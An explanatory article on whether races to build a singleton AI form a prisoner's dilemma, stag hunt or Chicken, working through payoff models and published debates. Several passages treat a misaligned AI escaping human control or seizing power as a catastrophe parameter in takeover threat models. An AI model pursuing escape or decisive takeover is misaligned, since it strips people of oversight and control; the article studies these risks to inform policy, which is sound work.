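# The One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma in Races to Build a Singleton AI: When Cooperation Is Rational and When It Is Not

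## The prisoner's dilemma and the idea of a singleton AI

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Game theorists have used it since the 1950s as their standard example of sensible individual choices that lead to a result nobody wants. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own control. Writers on artificial intelligence have connected the two ideas because an AI far more capable than any person or organisation might give its first builder that kind of control. Rival builders would then have to choose between holding back and pressing ahead. They might get to choose only once, and the loser might never recover.

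### Two prisoners and four numbers

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police arrest Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each has until the prosecutor returns the next morning to confess.

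The table below replaces prison sentences with points, where more points are better. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The numbers are the usual ones, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) used as dollar amounts in a version he gave to a group of players. In each cell, the first number is Tanya's score and the second is Cinque's.

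| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a player gets for defecting alone (5). The reward, R, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3). The punishment, P, is what each gets when both defect (1). The sucker's payoff, S, is what a player gets for cooperating alone (0). Any game of this shape in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

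Tanya does not know what Cinque will do, so she considers both possibilities. If he cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she should defect. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so again she should defect. Game theorists call defecting a dominant move because it is best for her whatever he does. Cinque faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1, although both can see that they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

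A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

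The argument for defecting requires each player to know only his or her own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Tanya could know nothing about Cinque's payoffs and defecting would still be her best move. The order of the payoffs matters but their size does not, so raising the temptation payoff from 5 to 5,000 would not change the reasoning. Size does matter when outcomes are uncertain, as when a hurried AI project might succeed or end in disaster, because a player must then weigh a large loss against its probability.

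The same encyclopedia entry gives an example that doesn't involve crime. Bill and Rose each own a cap and prefer the colour of the other's. Each can hand over their cap or keep it, and each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each gets 2. If only one hands over a cap, that person gets 0 and the other, who now has both caps, gets 3. If both keep their caps, each gets 1. Every trade between strangers has this structure unless something, such as a shop counter or a court, makes the exchange safe.

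Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians whom the Rand Corporation recruited after the Second World War to study military strategy, devised the game. Early in 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. (Albert Tucker added the prison story slightly later to make the game vivid for an audience of psychologists.) Nash read a draft of Flood's report and objected that people who play a hundred rounds can reward and punish each other, so their behaviour does not show that defecting would be irrational in a one-shot game, where players choose once and cannot respond to each other's choices. Most of the familiar advice about building trust and returning favours applies to repeated games, but Tanya and Cinque each choose only once.

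### What the payoffs must already contain

Most people who hear the story feel that the prisoners ought to stay silent, and many cite loyalty as a reason. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued that this reaction comes from a fault in the story, which is that listeners can't imagine the prisoners as perfectly selfish, as they are supposed to. An ordinary person would rather serve one year alongside a friend than go free while the friend serves three. For that person R is higher than T, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the prison sentences are.

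Yudkowsky therefore built a case in which nobody would feel loyal to the other player. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can get by working with a paperclip maximizer, a machine from another universe that cares only about how many paperclips its own universe contains. The machine can turn the same substance into paperclips. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each has one chance to grab more of the substance, but grabbing destroys some of it. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If only the humans grab, three billion live and the machine gets none. If only the machine grabs, nobody lives and it gets three. If both grab, one billion live and it gets one.

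The temptation to defect is real here, because few people would give up a billion lives so that a machine that feels neither pleasure nor betrayal can have two paperclips. Yet both players still do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, since two billion people survive instead of one billion and the machine gets two paperclips instead of one. Anyone who thinks cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma has to defend it in this case, where kindness to the other player is no reason to cooperate.

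In the comments under *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that textbooks already get this right and that the entries in a payoff matrix are meant to "sum up everything you care about", including the other player's welfare. Yudkowsky answered that teachers do say so, but that students who see years in prison keep reading the entries as years in prison. Neither disputed the rule, and applying it can change the game. Suppose the numbers in the table are money, and each player also values the other's money at some fraction of their own. At one tenth, the payoffs become T = 5, R = 3.3, P = 1.1 and S = 0.5, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. If each values the other's dollar as much as their own, cooperating is worth 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting is worth 5 and 2, so cooperation is dominant and there is no dilemma. The game remains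 a prisoner's dilemma only if the fraction is below one quarter.

The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma should already include any kindness a player feels toward the other, so kindness can't be counted again as a reason to cooperate. If the payoffs leave it out, they are wrong, and the player should correct them before deciding. For rival builders of AI, the correction could be large. Much of what each stands to lose in a catastrophe is the same, and a government that would be nearly as content with a rival's victory as with its own has little reason to race.

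### What a singleton is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world government with no independent space colony within reach, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. Bostrom does not treat singletons as good or bad in themselves. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, or it could be a tyranny.

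A breakthrough in AI is one possible route to a singleton. Bostrom wrote that an agency that gained a decisive lead this way could use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. Surveillance and other security technologies might then let it suppress internal challenges as well, in which case the arrangement could last forever. This would make the race for advanced AI a one-shot game, because the winner's rivals would no longer have the power to retaliate.

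A singleton would also make losing unusually bad. When an ordinary state ruins itself, its people can emigrate, neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and the example of better-run countries can inspire reform. Bostrom observed that none of these protections would work under a bad singleton. A player who cooperates alone in such a race might be stuck with the result permanently, or might not survive it.

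All of this assumes that AI is a winner-take-all technology, and people who had thought hard about that assumption disagreed from the start. In *Singletons Rule OK*, part of a public debate with Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky defined a technology as winner-take-all if some local group tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not the group takes it. Yudkowsky also described three possibilities during the debate. Progress might be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if the competitors share nothing. It might be steep, so that a leader who shares discoveries stays one power among several while a leader who hoards them pulls away. Or there might be cliffs, where one more discovery would let a single group take over even after everyone has shared. Yudkowsky put AI in the third category.

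In *Dreams of Autarky*, an older essay he brought into the debate, Hanson doubted that any small group could go far on its own, because every part of the modern economy depends on advances made elsewhere. In *Total Tech Wars*, he warned that a total war exists as soon as enough people believe they are in one. Expecting a single winner can help produce one, because groups that expect it stop sharing, and on a steep landscape this lets a leader pull away. Hanson said that anyone who claimed AI was more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed a very good argument that did not depend on this effect. Yudkowsky accepted that self-fulfilling prophecies could occur, but only on a steep landscape, and denied that AI was on one.

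A race is also only one way a singleton could come about. Nations might build one by agreement as support for it grew, perhaps after a disaster. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government, both followed world wars. A singleton that people set up in advance might share its benefits more evenly than one that a single state had seized. Bostrom's first example of what a singleton could do for the world was to prevent dangerous arms races, yet the race to build one would be among the most dangerous.

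### How the two ideas met

The prisoner's dilemma came up briefly in the 2008 debate. *Singletons Rule OK* mentions binding agreements, made in advance and enforced by inspecting source code or by continuous monitoring, as a possible way out of a winner-take-all race, and adds that less work might be necessary if rational agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma anyway. In the 2009 discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky whether two people who each design an AI to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would want their AIs to cooperate. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group Yudkowsky had co-founded, extended the question to states. More computing power would let AI systems run faster, or in greater numbers, than people could supervise, and a state might accept that danger to get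 ahead. Shulman expected the powers most careless about risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College, was probably the first to describe the AI race plainly as a prisoner's dilemma for a wide readership. In *Singularity Rising*, Miller (2012) wrote that an obedient "ultra-intelligence" would give a country control of everything and let it immediately shut down its rivals' projects. Nations that knew this might race at full speed even if they understood that haste could produce a machine that destroys the world. They might badly want an agreement but find that the prisoner's dilemma defeated every attempt to reach one.

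Miller illustrated the point with speeches by an imaginary American president, two of which match the two halves of Tanya's reasoning. In one, the president considers proposing that the United States and China monitor each other's AI programs, then realises that each side would show the other a fake program and continue the real one in secret. Because the United States would be holding back alone, the president orders the generals to proceed quickly. In another, the president believes that a Chinese AI would have a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, but admits to being willing to deceive the Chinese premier even if the Chinese AI were exactly as safe as the American one. This president wants to win whether or not the other side is dangerous, which illustrates the temptation payoff.

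The second speech opens with an order to strike China with a thousand hydrogen bombs. The president reasons that, with the rival gone, the American team could spend a decade making its own AI safe. The scenario is lurid, but real rivals do have more than the two moves in a two-by-two table, and one of them is to attack. Miller's speeches also rest on an assumed ranking of payoffs. A president who thought that a hasty American AI was likely to kill everyone would have no reason to prefer winning the race to a halt on both sides, and the game would then not be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) have since argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is not one.

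Miller posted these passages the following year in reply to Brian Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong. Tomasik thought that governments would probably end up in control of AI development and that whoever built the first general AI could take over the world, which made it "the ultimate arms race". A race would tempt each side to skimp on safety to finish first, and Tomasik cited a formal model of that temptation from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The post's remedies included stronger treaties, better verification and a weakening of national feeling, since there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. In the long run Tomasik favoured some form of global governance, which would amount to a singleton by agreement. The longer version hosted by the Center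 on Long-Term Risk also cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped the United States from pursuing a technological change it wanted and was able to make.

The comments under the post raise, in rough form, most of the disputes that later writers took up at length. One reader thought that AI research looked like a prisoner's dilemma and so expected no cooperation. Tomasik replied that many real dilemmas repeat, that an international body could set up side payments against defection, and that people who came to care about other countries would have different payoffs. Another reader asked what the "fellow prisoners in this one-shot prisoner's dilemma" were probably doing in their secret basements, and proposed changing the game through agreements and surveillance. Someone else answered that the surveillance would have to catch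 a few programmers in a few rooms in the most powerful countries. Tomasik conceded that checking compliance would be much harder than with nuclear weapons, but still preferred two governments, which could at least negotiate, to a dozen private developers.

One commenter there also challenged the assumption of a single winner, objecting that neither the first operating system nor the first search engine took over the world and that pioneers usually lose to bigger competitors that follow. A defender replied that the first hominid species to reach human-level intelligence was a closer comparison, and that a team with a human-level AI could run it at great speed to stay ahead. Neither analogy settles much, because search engines do not improve themselves or disarm their competitors, and the rise of the hominids took far longer than any government's planning horizon.

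Tanya's reasoning applies to builders of AI only if the winner can shut everyone else out and each builder prefers winning alone to a mutual pause. A builder can cooperate by pausing, which means holding back from the decisive AI, or defect by building it. If both conditions hold, building is better for each builder whatever the rival does, but if both build, they end up in a race that is worse for both than a mutual pause.

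## Writing down the payoffs and finding which game they make

Whether a builder prefers winning alone to a mutual pause depends on how much winning is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how likely a hurried project is to cause one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, puts these quantities into a model simple enough to work by hand. Much of the public disagreement about the race is about one of the model's numbers.

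### The race model

A side gains V if it wins safely and loses V if its rival wins safely. If the winner's AI escapes human control, each side loses D, and q is the chance that a hurried build ends that way. We measure payoffs relative to a world in which neither side builds, so a mutual pause is worth 0.

If one side builds and the other pauses, the builder finishes first. It gains V with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)V − qD. The side that paused loses V if the rival's AI is safe and D if it is not, so its expected payoff is −(1 − q)V − qD. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the possible gain and loss of V cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from catastrophe, −qD.

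| One side's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − q)V − qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)V − qD | −qD |

Tanya's method works here too. If the rival builds, building is worth (1 − q)V more than pausing, so building is the better reply whenever q is less than 1. Both cells of that column include −qD because a rival who builds creates the risk whether or not the other player also builds.

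If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0, and building is better only when (1 − q)V is greater than qD. Collecting the q terms gives V > q(V + D), or

q < V / (V + D).

Below this line, building is the dominant strategy. Both sides would prefer a mutual pause, worth 0, to a mutual race, worth −qD, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above the line, each side does best by making the same choice as its rival. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, a mutual pause and a mutual race, and both sides prefer the pause.

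If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for q is 10 per cent. The next table uses V = 10 and D = 90 and shows one value of q below the threshold and one above it.

| Outcome for one side | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Builds alone (T) | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pauses alone (S) | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent the order is T > R > P > S, and each side would cheat on a pause even if it were certain that the rival was keeping it. At 20 per cent R is the highest payoff, so a side that knows the rival is pausing has no reason to cheat. The remaining difficulty is knowing whether the rival is pausing. Strictly speaking, as *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply.

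The level of risk at which the dilemma becomes a stag hunt depends only on the ratio of D to V. It is 1 per cent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal in size.

### When two builders are more dangerous than one

The model assumes that only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. A commenter on the post proposed a game in which anyone's attempt to build a superintelligence ends in disaster, and the philosophy teacher agreed that the assumption is important. Let r be the chance that the loser's AI, if it escapes control, causes a catastrophe even though the winner's AI was safe. Joining a race then adds (1 − q)qr to the risk q that the rival has already created. Once q exceeds V/(rD), pausing is the better choice even when the rival builds. Pausing is then dominant, and game theorists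 call such a game harmony. With D = 9V, the threshold is about 11 per cent if r = 1 and 22 per cent if r = 0.5. If r = 0.1, no value of q is high enough.

In the model, q is also the same for a lone builder as for two builders in a race, although a lone builder has less reason to hurry. Suppose, with V = 10 and D = 90 again, that the risk is 5 per cent for a side building alone and 20 per cent when both build. Building alone is still worth 5 and pausing alone −14, but a mutual race is now worth −18. Each side does best to pause if the other builds and to build if the other pauses. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

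In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth suggests that Chicken may fit AI better than the prisoner's dilemma does. Kluth borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline, where an accident is as dangerous as an attack. Kluth does not assign payoffs, but the payoffs in Chicken make it a bad game to be in because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never stop.

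### A race in which nobody stops

In the post's model, cooperating means that nobody gets the AI. In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), somebody always gets it. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take over most of the thinking that matters to an economy or an army. They choose once, at the same moment, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Baseline corresponds to "pause" and accelerated to "build".

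The country that develops the technology first receives A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

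Against a rival at baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt when c is the larger. (The RAND researchers call the stag hunt a coordination game.) Against a rival who is already accelerating, the country bears c whatever it does, so it always gains by accelerating too.

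Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the temptation is larger than the cost when c = 1 and smaller when c = 3.

| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both at baseline (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Stays at baseline alone (S) | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Unlike the simpler model, this one accounts for how much haste helps. If x rises from 0.3 to 0.4, because laggards can steal or copy leaders' work, the temptation falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the dilemma disappears even with c = 1. Raising B has the same effect. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and the returns they collect along the way also count.

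Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, fixed the risk from racing at 15 per cent and asked how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the value of a safe win, before states would rather pause. In their model, racing does not guarantee victory, and a state that pauses may still win later. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure what it takes to win. By their formulas, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and a stag hunt from there up to about 8.9 times. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. Doubling their measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since cutting corners gives less of an advantage when states are less sure what it takes to win.

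Root (2026), also at RAND, got a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added risks that threaten both countries and grow over time. The models differ in nearly every other way, but in all of them a large enough danger to both sides can make restraint an equilibrium.

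### The case that building is dominant

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length from Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates who denies that nuclear arms control is a useful precedent. Two enemies can both build nuclear weapons and leave them in their silos, and neither fires because the other could hit back. Ash argues that AI does not allow this, because "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". A country that refrains from building AI has nothing to retaliate with, so it loses if the other side builds in secret and keeps control of what it has built. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

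The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lag of months might become permanent, so both sides of any treaty would be tempted to break it and race ahead.

Ash is right that pausing against a rival who builds is worse than building at every value of q below 1. A high risk of doom doesn't change this, because the rival's project brings the risk anyway. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the payoffs when the rival pauses, and there the lack of a second strike matters much less than Ash supposes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a nuclear standoff these payoffs: 0 if neither side fires, −2 for firing alone and suffering the reply, −4 if both fire, and −5 for being hit first. This is a stag hunt because retaliation makes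 firing alone worse than holding fire. In the AI race, the risk of catastrophe takes the place of retaliation, since a lone builder bears an expected loss of qD without any action by the rival.

The 50 per cent figure holds only if V equals D, meaning that winning is as good as catastrophe is bad. One commenter on the post noted that a catastrophe "just" kills everyone, while a winner could use all the resources humanity could ever reach to serve its own values. Someone who adds up the value of the whole future might put V above D, which would raise the line above 50 per cent. The same commenter doubted that real decision-makers reason like this. A government that considers the death of its whole population much worse than failing to rule the world has a much lower line.

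A more common argument concerns losing. In the version that a Lawfare article describes and rejects, the winner at best dominates the losing nation and at worst destroys it in a one-sided war. L is the loss when a rival wins safely, and it may differ from V. It appears in the payoffs for pausing alone and for a mutual race, but not in the payoff for building alone, (1 − q)V − qD, or for a mutual pause, so it does not move the crossover. Even if defeat were as bad as extinction, a stag hunt would not become a prisoner's dilemma, but each side would need to be surer of the other's restraint before pausing.

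Officials often defend racing by citing doubt about the rival's intentions. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This is a good reason to build in a stag hunt, where the best choice depends on what the rival will do. In a prisoner's dilemma it would be irrelevant, because building would be the better choice for the United States even if it could watch every Chinese data centre.

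### The case that restraint can be an equilibrium

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But losing control of an AI that could overwhelm every army would be catastrophic. Such an AI would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead of its rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Rival countries that saw it coming would have reason to attack first. Whoever commanded the system could also use it at home, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

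In terms of the race model, they deny that V and q are independent. Anyone who assumes that winning brings a decisive advantage, and so raises V, must also raise q and should subtract something from V for the danger of a coup. They also treat states as caring about survival above everything else, so dominating others is worth little beyond the safety it brings. For such a state, V is close to zero when the rival has agreed to pause, and even a small q puts the game above the line. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for a mutual pause, 2 for building alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone, which is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma).

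They did not derive these four numbers, nor do they take a position on how likely loss of control is. Their claim that any non-negligible risk is enough holds for a state that wants only to survive. A state that also wants to rule, with V = 10 and D = 90, is still in a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 3 per cent. Their argument about pre-emptive attack is the strongest, because it does not depend on anyone's view of how hard AI is to control. They allow three exceptions to it: the rival fails to see what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win. The first removes the reason to race, the second is unlikely for something that needs huge data centres, and the third means a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

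In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute several of the payoffs in the racers' view, which they write down as a prisoner's dilemma worth 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They list five ways a race could end in catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A misaligned AI might seize power, someone might misuse an obedient AI, a state might start a preventive war, successive disruptions might add up until societies collapse, or people might hand over control bit by bit without any single AI misbehaving. Because of these dangers and the damage that haste does to safety research, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1.

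Even with that change, racing is still dominant, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. To make restraint an equilibrium, they would have to lower the 4. They could justify this from their own list of risks, since a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, misuse it or provoke a war. They say in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would push the payoffs further against racing, but they leave this aside. Their case against racing therefore depends partly on a claim outside the table, that each side's conduct affects whether the other races at all.

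Their doubts about V are more telling. Winning may not bring domination if a rival is only slightly behind. An AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm opponents at level 15 but gain no decisive edge over those at level 29. They argue that a big lead would also be hard to keep, because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, and a state facing permanent defeat could sabotage or bomb a data centre. In the RAND model, theft raises both B and x, and either change reduces the temptation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues, against Aschenbrenner, that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then disarm or intimidate China without unacceptable losses, and that it might empower a dictator at home.

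The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly joined this side in November 2026. Their *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by Just Security, argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a one-shot game without enforcement, that can be true only if building alone (T) is worth less than a mutual pause (R), so they have to dispute the value of T. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call the competition a stag hunt, but they raise R by counting the prevention of shared mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other, as part of the reward for cooperating.

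Companies and governments are in fact racing, but that doesn't settle which game the payoffs make. *AI as a Trojan horse race* points out that a room of chess champions playing hard is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. People's behaviour shows what they believe about the payoffs, and they may be wrong.

### Mistakes in filling in the numbers

Leaving out q is the most consequential error, and modelers may not notice that it changes the game. With q at zero, building alone is worth V, pausing alone is worth −V, and a mutual race is worth exactly as much as a mutual pause. The game is then zero-sum, and neither side would gain from a treaty. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, describes this game. People who regret the race as a tragic prisoner's dilemma must think that q is above zero, because otherwise a mutual race would be no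 worse than a mutual pause.

Few AI developers put the risk at zero. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 per cent or more, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the risk "definitely non-zero". Roussel and colleagues took their 15 per cent from expert surveys, including data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of control. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they could be far too high or too low. If other dangers are real, q should also be higher than the figure for misaligned AI alone. Five independent risks of 3 per cent each combine to about 14 per cent, which is above the threshold for D = 9V, although each risk alone is well below it.

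Some people make the mistake of scoring a rival's victory as a total loss. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It counts Chinese domination as equal to extinction, so it takes the 10 per cent risk and builds.

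Suppose that a Chinese AI would carry the same 10 per cent risk and that domination is only a fraction k as bad as extinction. Holding back then brings a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of domination, so it is the better choice if 0.02 + 0.18k < 0.10, or k is below about 0.44. Any value the state places on winning for its own sake would lower that threshold. The choice can therefore depend on whether life under the rival would be 40 or 90 per cent as bad as the death of everyone, which people who say "we would be finished" rarely consider.

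Two rivals may share many aims, such as curing diseases and avoiding war. The effect of this depends on what a pause means. If it means that nobody builds, shared aims make defeat milder and pausing alone less frightening, but they leave the crossover where it was. If it means that both go slowly and one eventually builds the AI, as in the RAND model, shared aims raise B and directly shrink the temptation. With B at 7 instead of 2, the earlier example gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is too little to tempt either rival even when c is only 1.

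The payoffs must also be those of whoever makes the decision. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, pointed out in Time in 2023 that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while investors and researchers chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. Suppose the public has V = 10 and D = 90, and a company's leader, who stands to gain wealth, power and a place in history, has V = 60 and the same D. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a risk of 10 per cent for the public and 40 per cent for the leader. At a risk of 20 per cent, two publics would be in a stag hunt and could keep a pause if each trusted the other to keep it, while two such leaders would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would each break the pause.

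The last error is to assume that both sides want the pause. In deadlock, building is dominant and each side prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, so neither would gain from a treaty to pause. This can happen when the gain from a safe win, V, exceeds the loss from a safe defeat, L. Let m be the average of these two payoffs, (V − L)/2, which is zero in the basic model. A mutual race is then worth (1 − q)m − qD, and it beats a mutual pause when q is below m/(m + D). With V = 10, L = 4 and D = 90, m is 3 and the game is a deadlock for any risk under about 3 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10 per cent, and a stag hunt above that. A front-runner that thinks it will probably win can prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause even when L equals V.

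The prospect of longer life could make deadlock much more common. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* noted that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. The philosophy teacher replied that heads of companies might think this way but most government decision-makers do not. Someone predicted in another comment that officials will start to around the time they begin to take extinction seriously. An ageing leader might expect a cure from any safe superintelligence, including the rival's. If that leader values a win at 30 and a rival's safe win at 10, m is 20 and the deadlock extends to risks of about 18 per cent.

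Abraham and colleagues find that mutual racing is best for both countries only if the cost c is negative, which they consider implausible. Their result differs because cooperation still delivers AGI in their model, so racing only adds danger for the pair. A leader may therefore be in deadlock over a permanent ban but in a stag hunt over a slower build. That leader would reject the ban but might keep an agreement to build more slowly.

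## Checking whether the choice is made only once

In the race model, each side chooses once and cannot respond to what the other does. In practice, companies train one model after another, governments revise their policies every year, and each side can see at least part of what the other is doing. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish each other for cheating, so a prisoner's dilemma need not end in mutual defection. But the decisive AI may arrive only once, and its owner may then be impossible to punish. Repetition can therefore support cooperation only if a side that catches its rival cheating still has time to respond.

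### What a future does for cooperation

Suppose Tanya and Cinque play their game repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that after each round there is a chance w of another. Each uses a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − w) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is better when w is above one half. At w = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At w = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 5.25. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for w is (T − R)/(T − P).

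By the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. Mutual defection in every round is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

A known last round removes the possibility of cooperation. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly a hundred rounds. Both defect in round 100 because no later round remains in which to punish defection. Since both will defect in round 100 regardless, neither can threaten to punish defection in round 99, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

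Nobody knows when a decisive AI will arrive, so builders do not face this problem in its pure form. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again. (Something is common knowledge if both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.) A pause that expires on a fixed date would bring the problem back, because both sides could count down to the end. The greater danger for builders is that any round might be the last.

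### A little doubt about the other player

In experiments, people often cooperate for much of a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose length they know, although defecting in every round is the only equilibrium. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps et al., 1982) explains this by showing that cooperation can be rational for a while when a player is unsure of the other's options, motives or behaviour.

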